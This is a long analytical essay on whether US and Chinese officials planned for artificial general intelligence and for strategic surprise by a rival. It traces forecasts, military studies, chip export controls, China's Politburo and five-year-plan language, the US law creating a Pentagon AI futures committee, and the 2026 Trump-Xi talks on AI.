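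| Intelligence tasking | Weak: advice to watch for milestones abroad, and a study for an intelligence agency that mentions AGI | None found for AGI |
| Dedicated budget | Weak: research grants, but no programme to beat a rival | Weak: research grants, partly for brain-inspired computing |
| Secrecy | None found: researchers published openly | None found: researchers published openly |
| Contingency plans | None found | None found |
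| Diplomacy | None found | Weak: the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which are not a government text |

### How soon officials expected AGI

The American forecasts came from the White House science office and JASON, and both treated AGI as too distant to shape policy. The Trump administration was even less interested in remote dangers. When it announced a new committee on AI in 2018, it said it was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and would not accept international commitments based on fear of worst-case scenarios. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 meeting on AGI and the great powers, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues quote the statement as a sign of a hands-off approach to regulation. The statement did not mention AGI, but an administration privately alarmed about a rival's AGI would have been unlikely to choose those words.

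Officials could have heard shorter forecasts. In August 2017 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies emerging technologies, brought 22 people together in San Francisco to discuss when AGI might arrive. Duettmann (2017) reports in *Artificial General Intelligence* that their estimates ranged from zero to 80 years. The estimate of zero came partly from participants who counted civilisation as a superintelligence. Many saw a significant chance of AGI within 25 years, and the group gave some weight to it arriving in five to ten years, between 2022 and 2027.

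One participant, Tom Kalil, had been a senior official in the White House science office until that January, so at least one person who had worked on American AI policy knew of the early dates. But most of the others worked at AI laboratories or organisations concerned with the risks of AI, so the group was not a neutral sample. They also doubted that anyone could make a reliable estimate.

A larger survey found longer timelines. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports that 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading AI conferences gave a median date of 2061 for machines that do every task better than human workers. Asian respondents expected this more than 30 years sooner than North Americans did.

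Evidence from China suggests that officials there did not share that view, which would have given them more reason than Washington to prepare for AGI. According to Duettmann and colleagues, the mainstream view among Chinese AI researchers was that AGI was too far off for its particular risks to deserve much thought, although some well-known researchers opposed building it. Pan's estimate of 60 years is consistent with the mainstream view.

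### The Allen and Chan study

American intelligence agencies received a warning about general AI in a 132-page study by Gregory Allen, who later interviewed Chinese officials for CNAS, and Taniel Chan. They wrote it for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agencies' research office, and Harvard's Belfer Center published it in July 2017. The Washington Times (2017) quoted their judgment that general AI, and especially superintelligence, might pose "a potentially existential threat to humanity". Allen and Chan called the hypotheses behind this judgment speculative but plausible.

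That sentence describes a threat to humanity, not a Chinese threat to the United States. When Allen and Chan wrote about rivals, they had narrower systems in mind. They ranked future AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology as a technology that could transform national security. According to The Washington Times, the weapons they foresaw included robot assassins, very fast cyberattack machines, driverless car bombs and swarms of small explosive drones. All of these could run on narrow AI.

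To counter these dangers, they wanted the Pentagon to hold war games about AI and invest more in its own use of the technology to head off attacks by adversaries such as China, according to Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017). Allen also said in an online discussion that the White House had yet to address the military implications of AI. If he was right, the White House had no plan in 2017 for attacks with narrow AI, let alone for a rival with AGI.

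The study is good evidence that the intelligence agencies had access to serious thinking about general AI, but weak evidence that they agreed with it, because IARPA's job is to fund speculative research and Allen and Chan were outside authors. In January 2019, Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, still described the global AI race to the Senate in terms of systems for specific applications.

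In 2017, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project." His warning would be more direct evidence that the US government expected strategic surprise if the officials had believed it. But one of them later dismissed it as a sales pitch, and there is no public sign that the government changed its plans because of it.

Chinese military analysts studied the United States closely, but they also wrote about narrow AI. Kania found that PLA researchers tracked the Third Offset Strategy and wrote several articles about Deep Green, a DARPA project of the 2000s. Deep Green was meant to help a commander by generating possible courses of action, predicting their results and comparing them. This did not require general intelligence, and an officer would still have made the decision.

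### Money and secrecy

If either government had been racing for AGI, it would probably have had a large project of its own. In 2017 the researcher Seth Baum tried to identify every project in the world seeking to build AGI, and found 45. According to Duettmann and colleagues, just over half were in the United States, and almost all the others were in allied countries. The few in China or Russia had strong ties to Western organisations or to the international academic community.

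Few of the 45 projects in Baum's survey had military connections. Those few were American university projects funded by DARPA or other military agencies, which also supported many other kinds of AI research. Baum saw no sign of a major strategic effort by the American armed forces. The survey could have missed secret projects, and it depended on what developers said about their aims. But a government trying to reach AGI first would be unlikely to rely on a few university grants.

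Some Chinese military funding is harder to interpret. Kania describes a research institute that a university and a private company founded in late 2016. Its subjects included robotics, unmanned systems and "military brain science", and research and equipment bodies of the army, the navy and the missile force supported it. Since 2014 the speech-technology company iFlytek had also run a laboratory with the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university close to the armed forces, to work on language understanding and "human-like intelligence". Either the institute or the laboratory could have contributed to general AI. But iFlytek sold speech software, so it had a commercial reason to study language, and "military brain science" could just as well refer to devices controlled by a soldier's brain signals.

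A white paper by Duettmann and colleagues repeats a claim that the Chinese government had committed $150 billion to AI in its five-year plan at the time, against American spending of $1.2 billion on unclassified programmes in 2016. China's 2017 AI plan set no overall budget, but it did set a 2030 output target for the core AI industry of one trillion yuan, then worth $150 billion. Someone had probably mistaken this output target for government spending. The white paper also warns that experts on both sides may exaggerate to win attention, and that their claims can reinforce one another.

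The evidence on secrecy is clearer. In these years American companies and universities published most of their important AI research, and Chinese scientists published theirs in international journals. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse such as fake news, and nobody in government had ordered it to. If the two governments had expected AGI to decide the balance of power, they would have had good reason to stop this exchange of research, as the American government did with nuclear physics.

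A secret AGI project would have been hard to find, however. Duettmann and colleagues point out that satellites can detect nuclear plants and rocket sites, but computers used for AGI research might look just like those used for ordinary business. The absence of any known secret project is therefore weaker evidence than the open publication, which anyone could observe.

### Plans and diplomacy

The white paper also explains why a government that feared a rival's AGI would need a plan. The closer one country seemed to be to AGI, the stronger the incentive for others to stop it, perhaps regardless of the consequences. Suspicion alone could prompt them to act, because the leading country would struggle to prove that its system was safe or that its intentions were harmless. Officials who took this risk seriously would have had to decide how to check a report that a rival was close to AGI, whom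 to call and whether to threaten the rival. Neither government published such a plan or said that it had one.

Neither government proposed an agreement on AGI, though some outsiders did. Duettmann and colleagues cite two researchers' proposal for a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" under the United Nations, enforced by an international task force. Countries instead discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China, agreed a "common vision" on AI as a whole in June 2018. The Beijing AI Principles a year later did mention AGI, but the institutions and companies behind them could not negotiate for the state.

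In a 2018 review, Everitt, Lea and Hutter of the Australian National University wrote, "It could be said that public policy on AGI does not exist." They explained that governments seldom separated AGI from AI in general. Government AI policies mostly consisted of financial incentives, such as grants and tax breaks, and early work on ethical, legal and social questions.

Taken literally, the conclusion is slightly too strong, because the White House had given advice on AGI in 2016 and made general-purpose AI a research goal. But Everitt and colleagues were right that governments had no rules or negotiating positions specific to AGI. They had looked for any public policy on AGI, which would include plans for a surprise by a rival, so their finding also makes it less likely that such plans were published and overlooked.

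### The surprise both governments did fear

The PLA worried openly about being surprised by American narrow AI. According to Kania, its writers feared a "technological surprise attack" if China did not keep pace with American military innovation. They also feared a "generational gap", in which one side fights with weapons a generation behind the other's. The PLA had already fallen behind when the United States connected its forces through computers and networks, and it did not want to fall behind again.

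Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi of the Central Military Commission expressed this fear when he warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" He wanted China to "overtake on the bend", a Chinese expression for using a change of direction to pass a faster rival. The PLA also had a tradition of developing "trump card" weapons aimed at American weaknesses, so it hoped to cause surprises as well as avoid them. Kania considered the possible use of drone swarms to overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences.

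The PLA came closest to the idea of general intelligence in its response to AlphaGo. The program's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 led to high-level military seminars, and one Chinese commentary compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. Influential strategists concluded that AI could play a central role in military decisions. This was a big step from a board game in which both players see every piece and follow the same rules. But the PLA wanted better command software, not a machine that could do everything a person can, and some of its writers warned that AI was not "all powerful".

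American officials feared the same kind of surprise. Robert Work, for example, worried about rivals who let machines make decisions too quickly for people to keep up. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service told Congress that the armed forces had already used AI in operations in Iraq and Syria, and listed research in specific fields such as cyber operations, logistics and unmanned vehicles. An enemy could surprise the United States in any of these fields without being near AGI.

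### The "battlefield singularity"

According to Kania, the "singularity" that some PLA writers predicted was about the speed of combat, not AGI. Military planners often divide a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. AI can shorten each step by finding a target in a video, identifying it, suggesting a response and aiming a weapon. Once one side does this, its opponent has to speed up too, until the person who approves each action is the slowest part of the process.

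Suppose missiles will hit a ship ten seconds after its sensors detect them, but an officer needs twenty seconds to read the display and give an order. The officer can only decide beforehand when to switch on an automatic defence. Some ships already had such defences in 2017, and they used narrow software. A battlefield singularity would extend the same problem to much more of a war.

The PLA writers expected commanders to move from being "in the loop", where a person approves each action, to being "on the loop", where a person supervises and keeps final authority. Machines might do most of the fighting, but people would still plan, administer and command. A true AGI could do those jobs too. Liu thought the highest form of future intelligence would be a hybrid of people and machines, which also suggests he was not planning for AGI to replace officers.

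Even this limited idea had no official status. Kania attributes it to "certain PLA thinkers." She found no formal PLA strategy for AI and no agreed theory of how AI would change war. She also saw reasons for the PLA to resist automation. Its leaders preferred to keep decisions at the top, and the Communist Party would not welcome machines that threatened its authority. In 2017 Tencent shut down two chatbots after one called the party corrupt and incompetent.

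### Pecotic's argument that China could leap ahead

Adrian Pecotic argued in *Foreign Policy* in March 2019 that China was planning for more ambitious AI than the United States and could leap ahead as a result. This differs from the usual claim that China was spending more, because it implies that the United States could lead in every current use of AI and still lose by preparing for less ambitious AI.

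A comparison of the best-known texts seems to support Pecotic. The public summary of the Pentagon's AI strategy discussed maintenance, office work and help for commanders. China's State Council wrote about learning and thinking that would "approach or exceed" the human level, and research on brain-inspired intelligence. A Chinese five-year science plan from August 2016 also called for "human-like intelligence" based on big data, according to Kania.

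But the Pentagon's strategy covered one department that wanted to adopt existing technology, while the State Council's plan covered a whole country, including its laboratories. The closer American equivalent is the national research plan of 2016, which the Trump administration renewed in June 2019, three months after Pecotic's article. That plan named general-purpose AI as a long-term goal more plainly than the State Council did. The boldest Chinese phrase referred to human-machine hybrids, and most of the Chinese research programme came from Pan, who did not expect AGI for generations. China's written plans for general AI were therefore no more ambitious than America's.

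Pecotic's claim about attitudes was better supported. Chinese planners often wrote about leapfrogging, and the State Council set aside part of its programme for research that might change the whole approach to AI. Duettmann and colleagues heard a complaint that DARPA, whose job includes long-term research, often preferred small improvements that paid off quickly. A country that keeps looking for a new approach has a better chance of finding one, even if it doesn't expect AGI. This made a Chinese leap possible but not likely, because American companies and universities were also doing much long-term research without being told to.

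Pecotic's warning also doesn't depend on what Beijing expected, because a surprise requires only one side to be unprepared. If the American government was confident that AGI was decades away, it was more exposed to an early breakthrough, whether by a Chinese state laboratory or by a company with no connection to the State Council's plan. The early steps towards more general systems came mostly from American companies, an outcome neither government's strategy had predicted.

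### What silence can show

Public plans for AI could be as misleading as the American government's public statements in 1943, when it was spending heavily on an atomic bomb but didn't mention it. Officials write such plans to guide ministries, attract companies or impress foreigners, and may leave AGI out because they think it is secret, embarrassing or irrelevant.

The absence of AGI surprise from a government's public plans is only weak evidence that the government was unworried about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worried government would leave the subject out 70 percent of the time to hide its fear, while an unworried one would leave it out 95 percent of the time because it had nothing to say. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely, and then found no mention of AGI surprise, should raise the probability that the government was unworried only from 50 to 58 percent.

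An explicit dismissal is stronger evidence that a government was unworried. Suppose that 40 percent of unworried governments would publish one, but only 10 percent of worried ones, because it might mislead their own agencies. Someone who started at 50 percent should then raise the probability that the government was unworried to 80 percent. The White House's 2016 advice was such a dismissal, addressed partly to the agencies that would have had to respond to a real danger. It could have been meant to calm the public, as Bill Hibbard suspected, but JASON gave similar advice a few months later to the Pentagon, which was its main reader and did not need calming.

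Silence is also stronger evidence of secret work if it starts suddenly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Nobody has pointed to a similar gap in American or Chinese research on general AI before 2020.

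Classified records could change the answer. The most useful American ones would be the full Pentagon AI strategy, intelligence assessments of foreign AGI research and the scenarios of any war games. A funded and staffed order to track Chinese AGI laboratories would be much stronger evidence than a memo speculating about superintelligence. The United States normally declassifies historically valuable records after 25 years, with many exceptions, so files from 2017 may not appear until the early 2040s.

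China's archives law also generally keeps records closed for 25 years, but lets archives withhold anything that affects national security for longer. A Chinese file could change the conclusions here more than an American one, because a single paper on AGI from the Central Military Commission would be the first direct evidence of what China's military leaders thought about it in these years. American records would have to outweigh the public judgments of the White House and JASON.

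## When did AGI enter official planning?

AGI entered national policy in China on 28 April 2023, when the Politburo told officials to take the development of general AI seriously. The United States followed on 18 December 2025 with a law that requires the Pentagon to plan for AGI and to study whether US adversaries are pursuing it. Both governments had funded research on general AI before 2020, but neither had publicly asked its officials to do more than watch for signs of it.

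Some people in Washington had worried about a Chinese AGI for several years before Congress acted. If their worries affected policy in that time, it was mainly through restrictions on computer chips.

### The chip controls of 2022

The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body Congress created in 2018, did not build its final report of March 2021 around AGI. According to Transformer, the commission wanted a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with AI companies and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. All three proposals would make sense even if narrow AI were the only concern.

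In October 2022 the Commerce Department went further and barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, without a licence that officials would normally refuse. The rules also covered many chips that foreign companies made with American technology. A chip fell under the rules if it calculated very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data speed mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with a version for China with a slower connection, so in October 2023 the department dropped the data-speed test.

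The department justified the controls by saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, traces the policy to two other ideas. One was "compute governance", the view that restricting hardware is a practical way to control AI. Chips are physical objects that come from a handful of companies, whereas algorithms spread easily. The other was the search for "choke points", technologies that China needed but could not make itself.

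The essay argues that researchers first wanted to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and that in 2021 and 2022 the focus narrowed to China. Supporters of the controls feared that an authoritarian government would misuse AI, or would gain an unspecified strategic advantage if it reached AGI first.

Transformer cites the officials' careers as evidence for this account. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and served on the National Security Commission before he joined the White House. His background shows that the arguments about AGI were familiar inside the government, but not that they decided the policy. The controls also fit the official reasons well, since supercomputers can be used both to model nuclear weapons and to train language models.

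The timing also suggests that AGI was a secondary motive in 2022. The department issued the rules almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Transformer reports that senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after that release. Three beliefs then spread in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting "decisive strategic advantage". Together they form an expectation of AGI surprise, which is missing from the public documents of 2016–2019.

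The best first-hand evidence that a senior official took AGI this seriously came after Joe Biden left office. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, said on a New York Times podcast in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems. He said he did not love the term AGI, but thought such systems would bring great military and intelligence advantages and that the United States had to keep its lead. Buchanan had helped to shape the chip controls, so his views matter more than an outside commentator's. But he was looking back after two years of rapid progress, and may have been less sure in October 2022.

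### The Politburo's sentence on general AI

China's leaders publicly mentioned general AI before American leaders did. At a meeting on the economy in April 2023, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create good conditions for innovation and guard against risks. The main reason was probably the release of ChatGPT five months earlier, since Chinese companies were hurrying to produce their own versions.

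The month before, the leaders had heard a much more ambitious proposal from Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and belongs to a national body that advises the government. At that body's annual meeting, he proposed that China treat general AI as the present-day equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that produced an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite between 1964 and 1970. The Politburo's sentence set no date or budget and put nobody in charge.

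Beijing's city government put the instruction into practice on 30 May 2023, when it published 21 measures to promote general AI, none of which required achieving AGI. The city would pool computing power for universities and smaller companies, assemble better Chinese training data, support research on large models and test them in hospitals, banks, laboratories and government offices. It also wanted regulators to be tolerant of new products.

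By 2023 Chinese officials were therefore using 通用人工智能 for something less than AGI, roughly a large model with many uses. Transformer notes that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and sounds less momentous than the English one. That translation fits the city's measures, but Zhu used the same term for a technology he compared with the hydrogen bomb. Officials could repeat the Politburo's phrase without specifying which meaning they intended.

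### AI Plus and the five-year plan

China's later policies emphasized applying AI much more than developing AGI. At the Politburo's second study session on AI, in April 2025, Xi stressed self-reliance and practical applications. That August the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which resembles the Internet Plus campaign of the previous decade. Its targets were for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the policy, and described the policy's most urgent aims as economic growth and coping with an ageing population.

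General AI returned in the five-year plan for 2026–2030, published in March 2026, in which the government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach. This seems right, but a five-year plan is one of China's most authoritative policy documents, and officials who want money for AGI research can now quote it.

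Some Chinese scholars still deny that the government has an AGI policy. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, writes that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". Lu's essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Tsinghua University published three months after the five-year plan. Given the plan's reference to general AI, Lu's statement is wrong unless general AI and AGI are different things.

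Lu's account of China's overall approach is more convincing. Lu calls it a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state builds computing networks, opens up places to use AI and spreads it through the economy. AGI, if it comes, would be a basic capability for the whole country rather than an end goal. Lu sees the American approach as "model-centric" because it relies on a few large companies to keep improving their models. Lu thinks it is better at producing breakthroughs but could lock the country into one technique. The Chinese approach is harder to coordinate, and nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough.

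### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy that asked congressional committees to define AGI more clearly, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and work out a policy. Six months later another official body called for a race to build AGI.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in its annual report. The commission defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed human ability in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The money would go to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

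This is the clearest case of an American official body treating AGI as a goal to reach before China does. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's long report contained almost no evidence of such a race. Helberg also advised the head of Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System.

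Congress did not fund the programme, and many specialists thought it was a bad model. In September 2025, panellists at the Federation of American Scientists' forum on AGI were sceptical of a traditional "Manhattan Project for AI". One weakness of the comparison is that the government controlled the money, the laboratories and the uranium in 1942, whereas private companies owned most of the chips and employed most of the experts in 2024.

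Donald Trump's second administration still described AI competition as a race, but the goal was now to win customers. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, which describes the United States as competing for "global dominance". The administration planned to win by removing regulations, building data centres faster, using more AI in government and exporting American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer.

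Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports. Progress in 2026 has made that remark much harder to defend, but it was consistent with the administration's chip policy. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate all the others would have been very reluctant to allow those sales.

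In November 2025, Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to speed up scientific research in fields such as energy and materials. He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that the order places the country in a "decisive race". AGI might help with the research, but the mission does not depend on it.

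### The first American law on AGI

Congress made planning for AGI a legal duty in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), introduced in the Senate on 31 July 2025, had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The final act gave the committee a less specific name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but kept AGI among its subjects.

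AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's heads of research, intelligence, purchasing and finance. The Pentagon had to create it by 1 April 2026, and it must meet at least once every three months. Its main tasks are to:

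- write a policy for using and controlling systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, and when
- assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to develop AGI
- work out how people could override advanced AI in a chain of command
- prepare defences against an enemy's use of AGI.

The second task covers today's large models as well as chips modelled on nerve cells and ideas from cognitive science. The State Council called this kind of research brain-inspired intelligence in 2017, so the committee has to watch for a Chinese route to AGI that differs from the American one.

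Section 1535 orders a study of a rival's pursuit of AGI and planning for the use of AGI. Nobody has found either kind of order from 2016–2019. Planning was needed because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the September 2025 forum, the government had yet to develop "robust contingency plans" for future systems that pose risks to society as a whole.

The law is still a modest step. Section 1535 provides no money for building AGI, and its requirements expire at the end of 2027. Congress asked the Pentagon to find out whether any adversary is trying to build AGI or is close to it, but did not assert that any is.

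Congress also left AGI undefined, as Lawfare points out. Lawfare describes AGI as AI that could automate most jobs that require human thinking today, while DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses IBM's description of a system that can match people at "any task". A system that did most office work but failed at a few unusual tasks would meet Lawfare's definition but not IBM's. The committee can therefore choose how broadly to interpret its task.

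Its report is due to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish all of it except any classified annex, so the public may soon see the first detailed American military assessment of AGI.

The main texts since 2020 differ a good deal in their authority and aims:

| Date | Text | Standing | AGI or wide use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, final report | Advice | Wide use, and slowing China's chip industry |
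| October 2022 | US chip export controls | Binding rules | Neither; they deny China hardware, officially for military reasons |
| April 2023 | Politburo statement | Instruction to officials | General AI, without a goal or date |
| May 2023 | Beijing city's 21 measures | Local policy | Large models and their use, under the name of general AI |
| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, annual report | Advice | AGI itself |
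| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Presidential policy | Wide use and exports |
| August 2025 | China's AI Plus policy | Directive to officials | Wide use |
| December 2025 | Section 1535 | Law | Preparing for AGI, whoever builds it |
| March 2026 | China's five-year plan | National plan | Mostly wide use; general AI as a direction to explore |

### Is China racing to AGI?

People who think China is racing can point to the Politburo's statement, the line in the five-year plan and the state's support for institutes such as Zhu's. They can also cite the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, who have all said they want to build AGI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown, who had earlier traced Chinese work on brain-inspired AI, argued in 2025 that a state-backed programme in Wuhan was pursuing another route to AGI. The programme would place AI in factories and city services, where it could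 learn from the physical world. If they are right, some of China's wide use of AI is also research on AGI.

In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgment is about AI as a whole rather than AGI specifically, and a country could gain that influence by exporting cheap and useful models.

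The other side has better evidence about the Chinese government. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need. This is stronger evidence than the wording of any plan, because pooling chips would be expensive and hard to hide completely. China's economic planners have also compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time.

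Transformer's comparison of spending is less fair. It sets the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised against the $13 billion Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, but Zhipu is one of the smaller Chinese developers. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. The conclusion still holds, because Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year.

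Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think it will need a body to act in the physical world, while many Americans expect it to come from larger language models. A Chinese programme might therefore look different from an American one, and analysts who count chips might miss it.

China's restraint may be partly a result of the American controls on chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that relying entirely on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. A supporter of the controls could say that China isn't racing to build AGI because it can't, and that it would start if the United States sold it enough chips. Nobody can test this while the controls are in place, but China was already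 prioritizing wide use of AI in 2017, long before it lost access to the chips.

People who doubt that the US and China are racing to build AGI mostly describe the Chinese state, while people who believe they are often point to Chinese companies. A company could build AGI without a government programme, just as American companies built the first general-purpose models without one. There is good evidence that Beijing is not running a crash programme for AGI, but that is limited reassurance about what DeepSeek or Alibaba might achieve.

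### Who created the story of a race?

Transformer argues that American technology companies did much to create the AI rivalry with China and profited from it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

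Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did the most to popularise the idea of a race to AGI in particular. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power stations. He then started an investment fund that bought shares in chip, energy and data-centre companies, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

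A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make it false. Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, wants tighter controls on chips because he fears that China could overtake the United States if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If both companies can use the story of a race to support their positions, it probably did not start as one industry's plan.

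Officials and policy researchers also played a part. Congress created the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project, and the advisers behind Biden's chip controls came largely from research institutes. Transformer names Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded some of this research, among the influences on Biden's policy. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism more credible.

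American documents have also been misread. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the Obama administration's report, played AGI down, and Trump's executive order of 2019 does not mention it. Lu cites both to support the claim that the United States "began systematically laying the groundwork for AGI as early as 2016". A Chinese official who relied on Lu's history would wrongly think that the United States had a ten-year head start in planning for AGI.

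Such mistakes could be dangerous. The Cairo Review warns that if each government believes the first to reach AGI will dominate the other, either might consider a cyberattack or a military strike on the other's data centres. It adds that China might move against Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use. In 2017 Amodei, now one of the best-known supporters of winning the race between the two countries, warned that such a race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

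### "Super intelligence" and the talks of 2026

Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that US agencies call AI "super intelligence", announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), made American policy on AGI harder to follow. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the new term covers exactly what American law already defined as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, such as a spam filter. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

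The White House also reached an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six leading AI developers and created a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the plan, the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Giving the country's top intelligence official this role suggests the administration sees advanced models as a security matter.

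American diplomacy with China now uses the same vocabulary. The two governments held one official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue between their governments, according to Xiao and colleagues. They met again in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

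Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua researchers, says such a channel could be useful because a government may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more independent and harder to understand. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company by mistake, for example, a quick message from Beijing might prevent retaliation. The channel could help even without AGI, though the danger would grow as systems became more capable.

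Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims on 10 November, before a third summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Both subjects would belong in talks about AGI, even though the official label now covers every kind of AI. Bessent also said there should be "no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

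After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is vague, since an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute has taken part in the decision. Trump said he and Xi had also discussed superintelligence, but without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

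The United States tightened restrictions on AI chips just before Trump and Xi met. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions would test the improvement in relations. The two leaders may meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
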